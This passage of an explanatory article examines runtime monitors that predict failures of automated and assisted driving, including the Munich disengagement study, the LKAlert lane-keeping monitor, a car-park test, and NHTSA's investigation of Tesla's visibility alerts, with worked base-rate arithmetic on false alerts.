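The seven-second figure comes from the length of the clips. Each clip lasts ten seconds and the first window takes up three of them, so seven seconds is the earliest warning the test could measure. At 50 km/h, the car covers 97 metres in that time.

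In the dissertation, Kuhn added a third model that receives the car's planned paths. A car approaching an obstacle may still be driving straight while its plans switch between passing on the left and passing on the right, so the plans can reveal trouble before the car's motion does. Some of the recordings lacked these plans, so Kuhn added another month of drives, and the new data set had 2,624 disengagements. Kuhn kept a tenth of the clips for testing, with these results:

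| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 0.85 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.87 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.92 |
| State and images | 88.2% | 0.95 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.96 |

All three models together need 69 milliseconds per decision, fast enough for ten decisions a second.

Kuhn also rebuilt two older methods that need no recorded failures. One compares the car's steering with that of a second network, and the other measures how much five separately trained networks disagree. Their AUROCs on the BMW clips were only 0.58 and 0.64. The first method had earlier predicted disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot on highways with 90% accuracy, but Kuhn's version learned from much less data and covered city streets as well. The comparison still favours training on failures, at least for a carmaker with thousands of recorded failures.

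### What the monitor may have learned

In the clips that ended in a disengagement, the car drove more slowly on average, less steadily, and with more left turns than in the random clips of undisturbed driving. Left turns at German intersections are harder than right turns. A monitor could therefore score well by distinguishing busy junctions from open road, without predicting which junctions the car would fail to handle.

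The state model's mistakes provide some evidence of this. Among clips without a disengagement, the car drove almost twice as fast in those the model classified correctly as in those it misclassified, so the model often classified slow but successful driving as failure. A better test would compare failed and successful drives through the same junctions to show whether the monitor can warn of a particular failure or would raise an alert at every busy junction.

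Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement used as a label would have ended in a crash, because safety drivers are meant to intervene early. Other disengagements were triggered by the car's own safety checks, so the monitor partly learned to predict those checks' alerts. The dissertation leaves separating the two kinds to future work. Predicting the drivers' interventions would be more valuable, because the car would have kept driving without them.

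### From test accuracy to alerts on the road

In Kuhn's table, accuracy is the share of correct decisions over all time steps of the test clips. Half of the clips end in a disengagement, so a program that never raised an alert would score 50%.

The 85% in the 2020 paper is probably the share of disengagements that the monitor predicted seven seconds ahead, rather than overall accuracy. The dissertation gives similar figures for the three-model version, which detected over 86% of failures that far ahead with a false-positive rate below 15%. If the 85% were overall accuracy, a false-positive rate of 20% would imply a detection rate of 90%. The Technical University of Munich's press release, *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021), gives the 85% but omits the false-positive rate, the figure that matters most to a driver.

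Suppose a car drives 1,000 stretches of road, and 10 of them end in an intervention. A monitor that catches 85% of the interventions and has a false-positive rate of 20% on the other 990 stretches gives, on average, 8.5 true alerts and 198 false ones. Only about 4% of its alerts are true.

The result depends heavily on how often interventions happen:

| Stretches ending in an intervention | True alerts per 1,000 stretches | False alerts per 1,000 stretches | Alerts that are true |
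|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test clips | 425 | 100 | 81% |
| 10% | 85 | 180 | 32% |
| 1% | 8.5 | 198 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 199.8 | 0.4% |

The monitor is equally good in all four rows, but a smaller share of its alerts are true as the car improves and interventions become rarer.

All of these rates except the first are invented, because the published description gives the number of disengagements but not the hours of driving they came from. With 10 interventions per 1,000 stretches, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.9% for half the alerts to be true. At the same intervention rate, only 5.5% of alerts from the three-model version would be true, given its true-positive rate of 86% and false-positive rate of 15%.

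### Drivers and brakes

If each stretch lasts ten seconds, the 1,000 stretches take 2.8 hours and the driver hears a false alert every 50 seconds. There are about 23 false alerts for every true one. Most drivers would probably stop reacting to the alerts, including the true ones.

Seven seconds may also be too little time for a driver who has not been paying attention. Kuhn cites research in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to regain control after automated driving. The warning suits a driver who is already watching the road and needs only a prompt to take the wheel.

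Automatic braking needs less time, since the braking car in the first section could stop within seven seconds, but false alerts would then make the car brake unnecessarily. If one intervention in ten would otherwise have been a crash, braking on every alert would prevent at most 0.85 crashes per 1,000 stretches, and the car would brake about 206 times. If more than about one in 240 of these emergency stops caused a collision from behind, the monitor would cause more crashes than it prevented.

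Kuhn suggests a milder response, switching to a more cautious driving program when the predicted probability of failure is high. This response is untested, and the monitor itself has been tested only on recordings, not in a moving car.

### Forecasting lane-keeping failures

Monitors can also learn from failures in ordinary cars. Many of these cars have lane-keeping assistance, which steers within the lane while the driver supervises but sometimes drifts or switches itself off. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance*, trained a monitor called LKAlert to predict these failures 1 to 3 seconds ahead and explain them in a sentence.

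LKAlert uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text. It receives a dashcam image, data on the car's motion, and two pictures in which an older lane-detection network has marked the lane lines. Wang and Zhou chose an older network because many of the cars date from 2019 to 2022, and a modern one would have detected more than those cars could. If the older network cannot find the lane lines in heavy rain, the car's own system may not find them either.

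The most common causes of failure in the data were faded lane lines, lines hidden from view, and low contrast between line and road. One training example shows a sharp left-hand curve with clear lane lines. The system is still working normally, but within three seconds the car will drift right and almost leave its lane, so the correct answer is an alert that mentions the curve. A monitor for sharp turns should give this kind of warning. But Wang and Zhou don't report separate scores for curves or junctions, so the overall score could mainly reflect cases with faded lane lines.

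The test set had 456 images from failures and 544 from normal driving. The best version of LKAlert gave alerts for 213 of the failure images (47%) and 60 of the normal ones (11%), so 78% of its alerts were correct. It was right on about 70% of all images, compared with 54% for a program that never gives an alert. Training greatly reduced the model's false alerts but did not help it find more failures. Before training, it flagged 49% of the failures, but only 43% of its alerts were correct.

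With 10 failures in 1,000 stretches, these rates would give 4.7 true alerts and 109 false ones. About 4% of the alerts would be true, the same share as for the Munich monitor. LKAlert raises fewer false alerts but misses more than half of the failures.

The images make the task easier than it would be on the road. Wang and Zhou took an image every half second from the six seconds around each failure, then manually kept only those that showed the same problem as the image at the moment of failure. A failure without a visible warning sign would therefore contribute few early images. Some of the images they kept come from after the failure had begun, so the 47% includes late detections as well as forecasts and isn't a rate of timely warnings.

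LKAlert processes about two images a second on an RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card. If each image takes half a second, an alert meant to come one second before a failure leaves the driver half a second to react. Without the lane pictures, the model is more than twice as fast and its accuracy falls only from 69.8% to 67.7%, which might be a good tradeoff in a car. Wang and Zhou call the system suitable for real-time use, but they tested it only on recordings and have not yet studied how drivers respond.

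### Two staged hazards in a car park

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) ran two monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and laser scanners on its roof. The test took place in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany, so it provides evidence about real sensors and brakes but not about public traffic.

The first monitor compares two perception networks, one for camera images and one for laser scans. It checks only objects inside a zone around the car, because a disagreement about a distant object seldom matters. The zone grows with speed and shifts with the steering angle. The researchers stuck a picture of a car on a box and put the box in the ID.3's path. The camera network classified the picture as a truck, while the laser network found no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor triggered an emergency stop.

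The design keeps an object only if a majority of the networks confirm it, but majority voting is not useful with only two networks. Their disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Stopping was reasonable here because a box really was in the way.

The second monitor checks camera images for things absent from the training data. A person lay down in the car's path, a posture missing from that data, and the monitor again stopped the car. The researchers then retrained the perception network with the recorded images. On the second run, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alert. This shows that the car can collect useful training data from its own alerts, but the second run repeated the scene used for retraining, so it does not show that the network would recognise a different person lying at a different angle or at dusk.

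The framework also includes a fallback, a simpler program that groups laser points by shape and size without a neural network. The researchers have not yet tested switching to it. They call the evaluation qualitative and report no rates of false alerts or missed hazards. The indoor rover and laboratory race track tests did produce counts, but with smaller vehicles in simpler surroundings. Aslam and colleagues plan a quantitative evaluation on public roads.

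### Tesla's visibility monitor

Millions of cars already have a kind of runtime monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras, includes "degradation detection" software. This software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver, who must supervise FSD at all times.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating in October 2024. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on CarComplaints.com, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged had struck and killed a pedestrian, and three Model 3 cars had been in other incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents.

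Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and its monitor therefore failed together, which is a risk whenever both depend on the same cameras.

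Tesla changed the degradation detection after the pedestrian's death. A later analysis found that the change would have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them.

These findings show that the monitor has missed hazards, but they can't be used to calculate its detection rate. The investigation started from crashes, so it would not include cases where the alert came in time and the driver took over, for example in fog. To calculate a rate, NHTSA would need to know how often visibility dropped below a safe level with FSD engaged, and how often an alert followed. It would also need a count of needless alerts.

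In the latest reported step, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that cites the news site Electrek, reports that the agency wants everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title means roughly "radar saves us". NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Detecting the glare helps little if the driver doesn't notice the alert. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes an investigation or seeks a recall, so the agency has not yet ruled on whether the system is defective.

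### Rules on leaving the operational design domain

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. It requires an active system to recognise every situation in which it must hand control back to the driver.

The timing of a takeover request depends on whether the event is known in advance. For a motorway exit on the planned route, the system must ask the driver to take over while the car still has time to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For bad weather or missing lane markings, it must ask once it detects the problem. The regulation therefore requires a forecast only where a map or route can supply one. A monitor that predicted unreadable lane markings seven seconds ahead would do more than the regulation requires.

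FSD as sold to customers is a Level 2 system, so this regulation does not apply to it. NHTSA is instead investigating whether the cars have a safety defect. Regulators usually discover such defects only after crashes.

Requiring a system to recognise all such situations is easier than proving that it does. Aslam and colleagues note that the main safety standards for cars, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, assume a complete specification, which a trained network lacks. They add that the industry has no standard procedure for arguing that learned perception is safe.

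### What developers do not publish

Kuhn notes that companies working on automated driving usually keep their disengagement data private. The Munich study had access to BMW's recordings because the university and BMW ran the project together. Other researchers cannot check whether the monitor learned to recognise difficult junctions, or calculate how many alerts it would give per hour of ordinary driving.

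Even the official record on Tesla is mostly withheld from the public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation, nearly all either fully redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction. The public therefore knows the number of crashes but not the number of alerts, the threshold for degraded visibility, or how long drivers had to react.

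Tesla itself may not have some of these figures. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Without a reliable list of crashes, Tesla would also have trouble measuring how many of them its monitor missed.

Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether a fallback has caused harm. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In its crash reports, Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped, and the file on the system's approval in the Netherlands is sealed. Without those reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether a monitor stopped the cars or whether there was any hazard ahead.
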